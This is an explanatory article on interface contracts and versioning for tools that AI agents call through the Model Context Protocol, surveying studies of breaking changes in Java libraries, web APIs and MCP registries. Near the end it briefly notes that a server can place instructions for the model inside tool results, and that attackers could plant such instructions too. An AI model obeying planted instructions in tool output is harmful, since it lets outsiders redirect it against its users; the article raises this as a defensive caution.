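# Interface stability contracts for tools called by AI agents

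## What a tool's interface promises, and who relies on it

An interface contract is everything that a caller of a piece of software may rely on: names, the structure of inputs and outputs, defaults, the meaning of values, side effects, and advance notice of changes to any of these. Programmers have kept such contracts for their APIs (application programming interfaces) for decades, on the assumption that the caller is code a developer has written and tested against the interface. That code makes the same call in the same way until a person edits it, so a provider can break it by renaming one field.

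Language models now make such calls too. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act by calling tools, which are functions that, for example, query a database or send an email. Before calling a tool, the model reads its published definition, so it can often cope with a change that would break fixed code. Since at least 2025, engineers have disagreed about how much of the older system of version numbers and deprecation periods these tools still need.

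### One small tool

Suppose a company offers a tool named `search` that looks through its invoices. The program that offers the tool, called the server, publishes the definition below under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for discovering and calling tools.

```json
{
  "name": "search",
  "description": "Search the company's invoices by customer name. Read-only and free of charge.",
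  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string", "description": "Customer name" },
      "limit": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Maximum number of records to return",
        "default": 20
      }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "array",
    "items": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
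        "id": { "type": "string" },
        "customer": { "type": "string" },
        "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Total in euros" }
      },
      "required": ["id", "customer", "amount"]
    }
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and the two schemas follow JSON Schema, a standard for specifying which JSON values are acceptable. The output schema is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification for this part of the standard, also allows a display title, icons, and `annotations` that describe how the tool behaves.

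Steve Kearns (2026) points out in *MCP in production* that a model picks a tool from its name, description and schema, and he advises teams to review the wording as they would review the details of an API contract. Kin Lane (2026) argues in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You* that a tool description is input, part of the prompt that determines whether and how the model calls the tool. Of the 61,097 MCP tools he had catalogued, 58,937 had a description.

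A call for two invoices of a customer named Hansen looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search",
    "arguments": { "query": "Hansen", "limit": 2 }
  }
}
```

And the response:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "[{\"id\":\"inv_881\",\"customer\":\"Hansen\",\"amount\":1240.5},{\"id\":\"inv_702\",\"customer\":\"Hansen\",\"amount\":310}]"
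      }
    ],
    "structuredContent": [
      { "id": "inv_881", "customer": "Hansen", "amount": 1240.5 },
      { "id": "inv_702", "customer": "Hansen", "amount": 310 }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Real requests carry some metadata, such as the protocol version, that the specification's own examples also leave out. The records appear twice because older clients expect text, while newer ones can use the structured copy.

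### The path of a call

The host is the program between the model and the server. It runs the model, shows it tool definitions, sends its calls to the server and returns the results. A chat application or a coding assistant can be a host. A call goes through six steps.

1. The host sends a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with its definitions. The answer includes a hint about how long the host may reuse it, which is five minutes in the example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*.
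2. The host combines the definitions with the user's request into one prompt. Model APIs keep no memory between requests, so hosts typically send the tool names and schemas again each time, as Kearns explains.
3. The model reads the prompt and emits a tool name and arguments. Nothing has happened outside the model yet; it has only produced text.
4. The host parses that text and sends a `tools/call` request, perhaps after asking the user to confirm.
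5. On the server a handler runs, the ordinary function behind the tool's name.
6. The result comes back to the host, which passes it to the model or to deterministic code, that is, ordinary program code that applies fixed rules.

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes the same workflow, in which the host repeats the selection and execution steps until the model determines that the request is satisfied.

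The request in step 4 contains a name and arguments but no reference to the definition that the model had read, so the server runs whatever handler is behind `search` at that moment. The recipient in step 6 also matters, because a model that finds `total` where it expected `amount` will probably work out what happened, while a script that adds up the `amount` column cannot.

### Four layers, three parties

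It helps to separate the contract into four layers, since the model, the host and the code downstream lean on them unequally.

| Layer | In `search` | Does the model rely on it? | Does the host? | Does downstream code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | `query` is a string; every record has an `amount` | Yes, to write valid arguments | Yes, to parse and validate | Yes, to read the result |
| Meaning | `amount` is in euros; no `limit` means 20 records | Yes, through the prose | Hardly | Yes, with no way to check |
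| Effects | A search changes nothing and costs nothing | Yes, to decide whether to call or retry | Yes, to decide when to ask the user | Yes, wherever it repeats calls |
| Notice | Warning before `limit` disappears | Hardly | Yes, to refresh its copy and renew approvals | Yes, through the people who maintain it |

Shape is the layer of an interface that machines can check. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server that publishes an output schema must return structured results that conform to it. Clients are advised, but not required, to validate those results. Publishing a schema does not enforce it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that publishes guidance on MCP, a schema becomes an enforced contract once a validator checks calls against it before the tool's own logic runs, either at the server or at a gateway in front of it.

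The meaning of a value is harder to specify in a schema. The schema for `amount` accepts any number, so 1240.5 euros and 124050 cents are equally valid, and only the words "Total in euros" show which unit is meant. MCP leaves meaning to the tool's author; *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* describes the protocol as standardising "interoperability rather than meaning". Defaults are also part of a tool's meaning. A weather tool in the *Architecture overview* has a `units` argument that defaults to `metric`. If its provider changed the default to `imperial`, every call that omitted the argument would get different numbers in a response that was still valid.

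Servers can describe a tool's behaviour, including its effects, in the `annotations` field, but clients must treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they trust the server. *ToolContractGate* (2026) proposes checking every call against an approved contract that covers side effects and user confirmation as well as the input schema, access scopes and payload limits. The proposal is meant for cases where an operator approves a tool by name but its side effects or access requirements keep changing. The gate can stop a request that reports stronger side effects than the contract permits. It does not handle a server that changes its behaviour without changing its declarations, which the paper treats as a separate problem. Prices and rate limits also fit into this layer, somewhat awkwardly, because using up a budget is an effect on the caller.

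Notice differs from the rest because it concerns the contract's future. An MCP server can tell subscribed clients that its tool list has changed, and the client then fetches the list again. The message doesn't describe the change and arrives only after it has happened. That is enough for a model, which needs only the current definition and has no code to update. The maintainer of the invoice script needs to know before the change, while there is still time to update the code.

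Layered contracts of this kind are older than language models. In *Contract Aware Components, 10 years after* (2010), Beugnard, Jézéquel and Plouzeau revisit their 1999 classification of contracts into four levels: syntactic, behavioural, synchronisation (the order of operations) and quality of service. The syntactic and behavioural levels correspond roughly to shape and meaning. They expected software to check both levels before a program runs, in most cases, because programmers would write the behaviour as formal conditions that must hold before and after each operation. An MCP definition has no field for such conditions beyond its schemas, so most of the behavioural level is described in prose, which such software cannot check.

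### Breaking changes, loud and silent

A change to a tool is breaking if a caller that used to work no longer gets what it relied on, so the same change can break one caller and not another. If the provider renames the parameter `query` to `text`, a script that hard-codes `query` fails, but a model that has read the new definition uses `text` and its call still works.

If the model still sends the old name, however, the call fails visibly. The server finds that a required argument is missing and returns what MCP classes as a tool execution error, a plain-language message that clients should show to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. If the provider had removed `search` altogether, the failure would also be visible, but the server would return a protocol error for an unknown tool. Models are less likely to recover from protocol errors, according to the MCP specification.

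If the provider instead renames `limit` to `max_results`, a call that still sets `limit` to 500 passes validation. `limit` was optional, and JSON Schema permits extra arguments unless the author forbids them, which the definition above does not do. A lenient handler ignores the unknown argument, applies its default, and returns 20 invoices out of perhaps 300. This is a silent breaking change, meaning that the call succeeds without an error but the result is wrong for the caller. The two renames look like the same kind of edit in a changelog, but this one is far more dangerous. Switching `amount` from euros to cents would also be a silent breaking change.

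### Three ideas from before agents

Software engineers have a convention for announcing breaking changes, a habit for surviving them, and a gloomy observation about both.

The convention is semantic versioning. In SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a version number has the form MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH. The provider raises the major number for an incompatible change, the minor number for a compatible addition, and the patch number for a compatible bug fix. If `search` stands at 2.3.1, then renaming `query` makes it 3.0.0, adding an optional `since` argument makes it 2.4.0, and fixing a crash on accented letters makes it 2.3.2. Nobody may alter a version after its release, and a feature should spend at least one minor release marked as deprecated before a major release removes it. All this presupposes that the provider has declared a public API, since "compatible" means compatible with that declaration.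 The declaration may consist entirely of documentation, so nothing in the rules keeps a tool's description out of it. Common practice does: the programs that teams use to catch breaking changes compare structure, and Lane observes that a rewritten sentence passes every one of them. (MCP has version numbers for the protocol and for servers, and none for single tools.)

In *Tolerant Reader*, Fowler (2011) recommends that code consuming web services take only the elements it needs from a response, ignore the rest, and assume as little as possible about the structure around them. He derives this from Postel's law, the internet principle of being strict in what one sends and liberal in what one accepts. arc42, a reference site on software architecture, gives the example of a shop that reads four fields from a payment provider's messages. Over two years the provider adds a fee breakdown, a risk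 score and a metadata object, and the shop changes nothing. But ignoring extra fields doesn't protect the shop when the provider renames `status` to `state`.

A language model is an even more tolerant reader, because it in effect accepts whatever it can interpret. It can guess, for example, that `state` is the old `status`. Its guesses are usually good, but when it misinterprets a field it continues with the task, whereas a fixed reader that cannot find its field may at least fail visibly.

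Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, regardless of what the contract specifies. Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum's Law Mean for API Design?* applies it to developers who build on undocumented traits of an interface. Suppose `search` returns the newest invoice first, although its definition doesn't specify an order. A script that takes the first record as the latest invoice relies on that order, and so does a user's prompt that tells the model to open the top result. With agents, the tool's description is also an observable behaviour, because changing its wording can change which tool the model picks.

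### Two positions

Steve Krouse of Val Town, a website for writing and deploying JavaScript, argues that MCP servers don't need stable interfaces. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, he described ordinary APIs as promises, because developers commit code that relies on them and move on. If the provider breaks the promise, someone has to get up at two in the morning to fix the code. Models that call an MCP server read its definitions every time, he argued, so the provider has promised nothing and can keep changing the server. Two days later, in *Introducing Val Town MCP*, Krouse (2025) gave this freedom as a practical reason for having an MCP server, since it let the company ship faster. He also called the protocol dubious in that post.

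This reasoning has considerable merit. Hosts typically send the model the tool definitions with each request, so a provider who spots a confusing argument name can fix it that afternoon instead of keeping it for years. But the reasoning covers only the model and what the model reads. Code that takes the result at step 6 and a person who saved a prompt have both made the commitment Krouse describes. Scott Feinberg reports that a user's whole workflow broke when an MCP server shipped a breaking change, and he blames prompts that depend on a tool which "someone" then renames. This is one anecdote, with no detail about the model or the host, but it fits Hyrum's law, that people rely on things nobody promised them.

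Lane holds the other position. His article answers Nathan Booker, who had asked him on LinkedIn whether changes to an agent-facing API are breaking changes at all. Lane agrees that an agent will cope with a field renamed from `qty` to `quantity`, which would break every hand-written client, but he thinks this tolerance is limited to syntax. When the meaning, price or rate limit changes, he argues, agents do worse than the people they replaced, because a person who runs into an unexpected charge or a revoked permission files a ticket, while an agent retries, degrades, or quietly stops producing the result. In a longer version for his own site, API Evangelist, he adds that adapting to a change always takes resources. When a provider skips the deprecation notice, every consumer bears the burden in tokens, delay, retries and wrong answers. He says nobody is measuring how large that burden is.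 He counted registry entries and tool descriptions rather than agent failures, so his claim that agents handle such changes worse than people rests on reasoning about incentives and on his experience with APIs.

The previous October, Sandoval (2025) had made a related complaint in *The Weak Point in MCP Nobody's Talking About*, that most models could not yet reliably identify and correct subtle changes of meaning. Models have improved a great deal since, and a strong one might well notice that an invoice is a hundred times larger than before. But ability helps only when there is something to notice. If a tool's default limit falls from 20 to 5 and its definition doesn't change, the five records it returns look just like the records of a customer with only five invoices.

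Krouse and Lane, then, agree about renamed fields. They disagree about whether the model is the only caller that matters, and about changes that don't appear in what the model reads. Some providers already combine parts of both approaches. According to its *Versioning & breaking changes*, the retail data company EDITED keeps version numbers in the web addresses of its conventional APIs but changes its MCP server continuously, with no release schedule. It also gives the MCP server a contract version and a fingerprint that clients can read from the connection, and records every change that affects callers in a dated changelog, with breaking changes flagged and migration steps attached.

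## How often interfaces change, in libraries, web services and agent tools

Krouse and Lane disagree about how much trouble a change causes the caller. How often changes happen is a separate question, and researchers have been counting changes in software libraries and web services for more than a decade. The figures below for MCP servers all date from 2026, and most describe a server's entry in a public directory, because the tools behind the entry are harder to observe.

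### Java libraries and their version numbers

Much of the older evidence comes from Maven Central, the public repository from which Java projects download libraries (packages of code written by others). It keeps old releases with their version numbers, so researchers can compare each release with the one before it and check whether the new version number correctly indicated changes that could break existing code.

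*Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository* (Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser, 2017) analyses a July 2011 snapshot of 22,205 libraries, with about seven releases each. The study used a program called Clirr to compare neighbouring releases and find changes that break binary compatibility, meaning that a program compiled against the old release no longer links with the new one. Removing a method or changing its return type has this effect. Of 80,589 releases, 30.0% contained at least one such change. The share was 35.8% for major releases, 35.7% for minor ones and 23.8% for patches, though semantic versioning allows none in minor releases or patches. Because minor releases were about as likely as major ones to break compatibility, users could learn almost nothing about that risk from whether a release was labelled major or minor.

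The test was a little harsh, because most of the releases in a 2011 snapshot are older than the rules of semantic versioning, which Raemaekers and his co-authors date to 2010. They respond that the rules only codified what careful developers already did.

Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with a stricter protocol in *Breaking Bad?*. They kept only libraries with at least one outside user, whereas the original had included libraries that nobody used. They also left out parts that developers had marked as experimental or internal, and replaced Clirr, whose development had stopped in 2005, with a more accurate comparison tool. On the same 2011 snapshot, 72.7% of major releases and 50.1% of minor releases broke something, so the version number did help predict breakage after all. The combined share for minor and patch releases was 30.5%, close to the original's 29.0%.

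In a second snapshot, which runs to September 2018 and yields 119,879 upgrades, a smaller share of minor and patch releases, 20.1%, were breaking. The annual share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

The replication's abstract reports that 83.4% of upgrades comply with semantic versioning. The 19,868 upgrades that violate it make up 16.6% of all upgrades but 20.1% of minor and patch releases, because major releases and versions below 1.0 count as compliant whatever they contain. The 20.1% figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether a minor update is safe.

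The replication also found that the breaking changes affected only 7.9% of 293,817 client projects, mostly because library developers tend to remove things that no client uses. Clients that did use the removed things were very likely to break. Additions can also break code. In 2013, a minor release of the JavaServlet library added one method to an interface, and a class in the Spring framework that was declared to implement the interface no longer implemented all of it.

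Maven packages may comply with semantic versioning less often than packages elsewhere. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) cites work by Decan and Mens, who found that most packages in four other repositories, including npm for JavaScript, complied. They also found that developers misused semantic versioning in packages before version 1.0.0.

### Breaks that leave the signature alone

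A binary compatibility test checks only an interface's structure, so it would miss a change in units from euros to cents. Raemaekers and his co-authors acknowledge this limitation and call their percentages an underestimate.

Finding changes in behaviour requires running the code. Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications*, took 8,086 Java projects whose tests all passed and updated their outdated dependencies to the latest stable version, one at a time. They excluded updates that stopped a project from compiling, since those are structural breaks. They then reran the project's own tests, repeating failures ten times to weed out tests that fail at random. Of 30,548 updates, 704 (2.30%) broke a test through changed behaviour. One library that caused such failures was jsoup, which processes web pages.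 Between versions 1.7.3 and 1.8.1, it kept every method's name and types but began ending certain HTML tags with `>` instead of `/>`.

Two thirds of the behavioural breaks arrived in minor or patch releases, but most updates were minor or patch updates. Among major updates, 3.52% broke a test, compared with 2.26% of minor and 1.60% of patch updates. So the version number helps a bit in predicting breaks here as well, though less than its rules suggest.

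The 2.30% is certainly too low, because 43% of the candidate projects had no tests and were dropped, and tests in the rest cover only some of what a project does with a library. About 59% of the distinct failures were crashes or similar errors, which a user would have noticed without any test. Almost all of the other 41% came to light because a test compared a result with the expected value. Without that comparison, the program would have continued with the wrong value, which is a silent breaking change.

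*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, reports that in 162 of 296 behavioural incompatibilities in Maven libraries, a method kept its signature but returned a different value or structure. Often the change is an improvement. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Python's `sum()`, which returns a more accurate decimal number in newer versions. A company ledger that stores totals from an older version then no longer matches the new results.

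Providers do not always regard changes in behaviour as breaking. *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) reports interviews with 17 practitioners who maintain interfaces between services. All 17 treated deletions and renamings as breaking changes, but only five said the same of changed behaviour, such as a timestamp that moves to another time zone. Some participants deliberately changed behaviour to avoid a structural change. A schema can therefore stay the same because the provider changed the behaviour instead, which a schema comparison does not detect.

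### Web services, where the old version can disappear

A developer who dislikes a new library release can stay on the old one, and many do. Maven encourages this. Its projects name one exact version by default, while npm projects usually accept any update labelled as compatible, according to *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025). Jayasuriya's sample contained more than 30,000 outdated dependencies, although the repositories date from before 2020 and some owners had probably stopped working on them. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026) notes that many deprecated APIs stay in use for years. Developers who stay on an old version avoid breaking changes but miss security fixes.

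With a web API, the developer's choice depends on the provider, because the code runs on the provider's machines. When the provider replaces that code, the old behaviour is gone for everybody. Espinha, Zaidman and Gross (2014), in *Web API Growing Pains*, describe clients as tightly tied to their provider's policy on changes, even if the two programs are only loosely connected technically. A version number in the web address can reduce this dependence if the provider keeps the old address working. *Web API Fragility* (2014) found that only 16 of 48 mobile applications used web APIs with any form of versioning.

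Versioning has since become more regular. Serbout and Pautasso (2023), in *An empirical study of Web API versioning practices*, collected the histories of 7,114 web APIs from GitHub, where developers had stored descriptions of them in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists an API's addresses, inputs and outputs. Only 76 of the APIs never had a version identifier. But about a third (2,390) ever changed theirs, although each history contained at least ten edits. An unchanged identifier doesn't necessarily mean that a breaking change went unmarked, since many edits just fix a typo or add an example.

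In the same data, providers rarely appear to run old and new versions side by side. Only 135 APIs, or 2%, listed addresses for more than one version at once, and the most versions listed for any API was 14. This count probably misses providers who keep each version in a separate file. A file on GitHub also doesn't prove that anyone ever ran the service.

In a follow-up, *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, Serbout and Pautasso (2024) examined whether version numbers match the changes made. They compared successive descriptions of 3,075 APIs that used semantic version numbers throughout and had released at least one new version, and sorted 506,273 changes by their likely effect on a client. They classed about 30% as breaking, 36% as harmless, and the remaining 34% as undecidable, because the effect depends on how tolerant the client or server is. For example, an extra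 field in a response causes problems only for a client that rejects unknown fields.

At most 517 APIs raised the major version number every time they made a breaking change, even if every undecidable change was harmless. Another 927 never made a breaking change. The most widespread breaking change, removing an address without first deprecating it, occurred in 246 major upgrades, 629 minor ones and 557 patches.

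Many of the changes in the undecidable third would be harmless to an agent whose model can read an unfamiliar response. The same change could then break one caller of a tool but not another, so a provider couldn't classify it by comparing only the tool's old and new descriptions.

### MCP servers: the tools themselves

Some MCP servers are packages that a user installs and runs, like a library, and others are remote services, like a web API. A user can in principle keep using one version of a package, but the provider of a remote server decides when it changes.

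*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) is the only one of the 2026 measurements that follows actual tools. Liu, Hu and colleagues needed realistic changes to test how agents cope with them, so they traced 515 servers through their npm release histories, covering 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools. They compared the tools in each server's first version with those in its latest. Of the initial tools, 32.5% had changed and 22.1% were what the paper calls deprecated. Elsewhere the paper describes the whole group as "deleted or replaced", so "deprecated" here seems to mean removed, rather than marked with a warning. Servers also grew over time, with more tools, more parameters and longer descriptions.

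Removed and modified tools together make up 54.6% of initial tools. Removing a tool causes a problem for every caller that used it, but "modified" covers a much wider range of changes, some of them harmless to callers. The most common change in the sample was an edited tool description, which doesn't affect a script and may or may not affect a model. The survey doesn't separate edits that would break a caller from those that wouldn't. It also gives no monthly rate, since a server's first and latest versions may be weeks or more than a year apart. Liu's team kept only servers they could deploy, which probably favours better-maintained ones.

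For remote servers, they took a separate sample of 1,869 repositories from Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers, and tested them every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, and a server that doesn't respond is among the most severe breaking changes for a caller.

These figures are weak evidence about how often interfaces change, though they are good evidence that small hosted servers are unreliable. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to compatibility conflicts that arise as servers evolve, because most of the failures were "Bad Request" and "Internal Server Error" responses. That is possible, but these responses show only that a request failed. The owner may have abandoned the project, let a database subscription lapse, or begun to require a login. More than a quarter of the servers already failed in the first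 week, before the researchers could have observed any change.

### MCP servers: the registry entry

A registry is a public directory that lists MCP servers under stable names. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole official registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, he compared each version with the next, checking the server's description, the packages it offers for installation, and the web addresses of its remote endpoints. At least one of these three fields had changed in 51.1% of those servers.

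He then sorted the changes into types. A change was additive if something new appeared next to the old (21.0% of servers), breaking if a package or an endpoint disappeared (15.7%), and "silent semantic" if every identifier stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed (40.6%). A server can fall under several types.

Treating the 40.6% as the share of servers with silent breaking changes would overestimate the problem by an unknown and possibly large factor. Kraishan's scheme counts every rewritten description as a silent change, whether the author changed what the server does or corrected a spelling mistake. Rewritten descriptions turned up in 3,242 servers, about nine in ten of those with a silent change, so the figure mostly counts servers whose authors edited a short text.

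The census may also miss some interface changes, because none of the 72,606 registry records contains a tool's name, parameters or description. If the owner of the invoice server renamed `limit` to `max_results` and left the registry entry alone, the census would record no change. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool declarations from the servers' source code, but all from a single moment, so they can't show how the tools changed over time.

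Of the servers with several versions, 370 (4.2%) moved a remote endpoint to a different host while keeping their name in the registry. The protocol does not notify users who installed the server before the move. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were ordinary migrations to another hosting provider, but says that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The share must be higher among servers that have a remote endpoint, because the 4.2% is calculated from a total that includes servers without one.

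He also found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding, and he attributes the link to careless working habits. An automated scanner produced the security findings, and only 56% of the sample he checked by hand were real.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the same registry over 89 days, from the end of April to the end of July 2026, while it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. He fingerprinted each server's whole entry and its description separately to detect changes in either. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some field, but only 3.3% of descriptions did.

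These numbers are low for a registry with a reputation for churn, and Bharti shows how a higher estimate could arise. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes hit a random set of servers, the share changed after 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30, or about 36%, three times what he measured. The measured share is lower because the same servers change repeatedly. Of the servers he could follow long enough, 75.2% never changed, while the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. New servers changed much more often than established ones. In a group he could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per thousand server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

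His "description" is the registry's blurb, which is at most 100 characters long. He notes that it isn't the text a model reads before calling a tool. However, the blurbs for 861 servers include the number of tools, and that number rose 248 times and fell 17 times. This fits the growth Liu's team saw in the npm packages.

Kraishan's 51.1% and Bharti's 75.2% of servers that never change have different denominators, which is why they seem to contradict each other. Kraishan left out the 12,743 servers with a single version. Counting these as unchanged lowers the share of all servers that changed to 21.0%, near the 24.8% in Bharti's panel. The comparison is rough because Bharti counts changes in any field and covers a shorter time, but the two studies agree that most entries in the same registry don't change and a minority keep changing.

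However, an unchanged registry entry is weak evidence of the server's condition. Only 133 of the servers in Bharti's snapshots, under 1%, were missing from the registry at the end, but nearly half of the hosted servers in Liu's sample no longer worked after twelve weeks. The samples come from different directories, but servers can clearly stop working long before anyone removes them from a directory.

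### Libraries and agent tools side by side

| Study | What it counts | Over what stretch | What counts as a change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raemaekers and colleagues | Minor and patch releases of Java libraries | One release to the next | Old compiled code no longer links | 29.0% |
| Ochoa and colleagues | The same, for libraries with an outside user, up to 2018 | One release to the next | The same | 20.1% |
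| Jayasuriya and colleagues | Updates of a library in a tested project | Version in use to latest | The project compiles but behaves differently in a test | 2.3% |
| Serbout and Pautasso | Web APIs with semantic version numbers | Whole history | A change to the description that is likely to break clients | 70% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools in the first version of an npm server | First version to latest | Tool modified or gone | 54.6% |
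| Kraishan | Servers with several registry versions | Whole history, at most 11 months | Different blurb, package or address | 51.1% |
| Bharti | All servers in the registry | 30 days | Any difference in the entry | 11.9% |

The figures in the last column are two or three times as high for agent tools as for Java libraries, but this doesn't mean the tools are that much less stable, because the figures cover different spans of time. A Maven figure covers one step between releases, while Liu's covers a server's whole history, which averages 18 versions. If each new version altered about 4.5% of the tools, more than half would have changed by the eighteenth. This is only an illustration, since real changes come in clusters, as Bharti's data show. The figures also count different units. Maven's counts whole libraries, and a library is counted as broken if even one declaration is removed (the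 median library in the newer Maven data had 220), while Liu's counts individual tools. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the chance that a given method or a given tool breaks in a given month.

Age is another difference. The official MCP registry was eleven months old when Kraishan copied it, and the Maven data begin with a year in which two thirds of minor and patch releases contained breaking changes. Perhaps agent tools will also become more stable, and Bharti's finding that servers change less after their first weeks supports this. But Ochoa's team suggest that Maven releases improved because clients became less willing to tolerate breaking changes. Users can have that effect. The developers of the testing library JUnit once withdrew breaking changes from a trial release after complaints. Lane points out that models don't file tickets, so if complaints are what lead providers to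 avoid breaking changes, providers may have less reason to avoid them in tools that models call.

The studies define a change too differently for recalculation to make their figures comparable. The Maven studies count a change only if it stops old code from linking, so they miss every change of meaning. Kraishan and Bharti count any edit to an entry, including many that no caller will notice. Applied to MCP servers, the Maven rule would ignore tool descriptions. The agent literature lacks a design like Jayasuriya's, which runs a real caller before and after each update to check whether its result is still right.

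Such a study would need data on callers, which the three MCP measurements lack. In Maven, a fifth of minor and patch releases broke something, yet breaking changes affected only 7.9% of clients. Most MCP servers have few users. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub, and about 7,000 had none. A single change to a popular server could affect thousands of agents, but all three data sets would give it the same weight as a change to a server that nobody calls.

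Researchers could already repeat one part of the Maven work on the packages in Liu's sample. These have npm version numbers, so researchers could check how often a release numbered as compatible removed a tool or added a required parameter. The survey doesn't report this. The test is harder for remote servers because an outside observer would have to save the tool list at regular intervals.

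## What MCP versions and what it leaves unversioned

MCP doesn't give individual tools version numbers, so a provider can change a tool completely without changing any number that a caller has to check.

### Two version numbers and a gap

MCP identifies each protocol version by the date of its last backward-incompatible change. The current version is 2026-07-28. Compatible improvements don't change the date, according to Model Context Protocol's versioning guide. Every request now includes the version date. If a server doesn't support the requested version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, so the client can pick one and try again.

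A provider who lists a server in the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry must give each publication a unique version string and can't edit the record afterwards. The registry documentation recommends semantic versioning but permits any string that doesn't look like a range. In 66,954 publication records from 20,359 servers, Lane found for API Evangelist (2026) that 96.9% of the version strings parse as semantic versions. But 59.5% of the servers had published only once, so their version numbers have never had to indicate a change.

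The provider of a remote server can replace the program at its address without publishing anything, so the software can change while the permanent record that points to it stays the same. The version a server reports can also differ from its package version. *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026) mentions a server named `server-everything` that reported version 1.0.0 while its package was at 0.6.25.

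A tool's definition has no version field. Suppose the provider of the invoice server renames the `limit` argument of `search` to `max_results` on Tuesday. On Wednesday, a host that still holds Monday's definition sends this request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search",
    "arguments": { "query": "Hansen", "limit": 500 },
    "_meta": {
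      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "invoice-assistant",
        "version": "1.4.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The request contains the protocol revision and the version of the host's software, but no version for `search`. The protocol revision is the same on Monday and Wednesday, so the version check passes, and the user gets 20 invoices and no error message.

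The server's release number helps a little. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says servers should identify themselves in the metadata of every result. A careful provider would have moved from 2.3.1 to 3.0.0 on Tuesday, and a careful host could notice the new number in the response, but only after the call had run. The number also covers the whole server, so if one of its forty tools changes, callers of the other thirty-nine get a false alarm.

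### How a host finds out

A host learns that a tool has changed by requesting the tool list again. The specification provides two hints about when to do so, a cache lifetime and a change notification.

The lifetime is new in the July revision. Every complete answer to `tools/list` must now include `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds the client may treat the list as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) gives the condition as `now < t_received + ttlMs`. Suppose a host fetches the list at 10:00 with a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes), and the provider renames `limit` at 10:01. Until 10:05 the host can keep showing the model the old definition without violating the specification. The lifetime is only a hint, and the provider hasn't promised to keep the tools unchanged for that long. After 10:05 the host should fetch the list again when it next needs it, but if that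 request fails, it may keep using the old copy.

The official Python library sets the list's lifetime to zero by default, so the list counts as stale immediately. But Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* lets clients decide whether to honour this lifetime.

A server can deliver a long tool list in pages, each with its own lifetime, and the specification doesn't guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other. If the provider changes the list between two fetches, a tool may appear twice in the host's copy or not at all. A server may also show different tools to different users, so a tool can disappear when a user's permissions change.

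A notification can shorten the wait. The client opens a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and asks to be notified when the tool list changes. When it does, the server should send a message, and the client should then treat its copy as stale, even if the copy's lifetime hasn't expired. In the example, the host would learn of the change at about 10:01. However, servers don't have to offer notifications, and clients don't have to subscribe. The specification ties the message to a change in the "list of available tools", which clearly covers a new tool but less clearly covers a reworded description of an old one.

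If a host ignores both clues, its model keeps writing calls from the old definition and never receives the definitions of new tools. The specification allows the client to refresh the list early when a call fails because the tool is gone or now requires another argument, so a host can recover from these cases even if it normally keeps its copy for days. The renamed `limit` produces no error, so the host has no reason to refresh.

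Nobody appears to have counted how many hosts handle the notification. The operator of an MCP platform complains in MCProspero's *RFC 001* (March 2026) that most clients don't, but this is one operator's impression and predates the cache lifetimes. In *Best Practices for MCP Server change*, Mike Kistler similarly advises server developers not to expect or require clients to update their lists.

When MCProspero's server detects a client with old definitions, it adds an instruction for the model to the tool's response. If guidance has changed, the model updates itself silently. If there are new tools or arguments, it mentions at a natural pause that the user could reconnect. After a breaking change, it stops and asks the user to reconnect. This works with hosts that ignore notifications, but it depends on the model following an instruction inside a tool result. Hosts have good reason to be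 wary of such instructions, because an attacker could write them too.

### Proposals for tool versions

The MCP specification changes through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). To be accepted, a proposal needs a working prototype, a sponsor and votes from more than half of the project's Core Maintainers. Two proposals with numbers from the autumn 2025 sequence address MCP's lack of tool versions.

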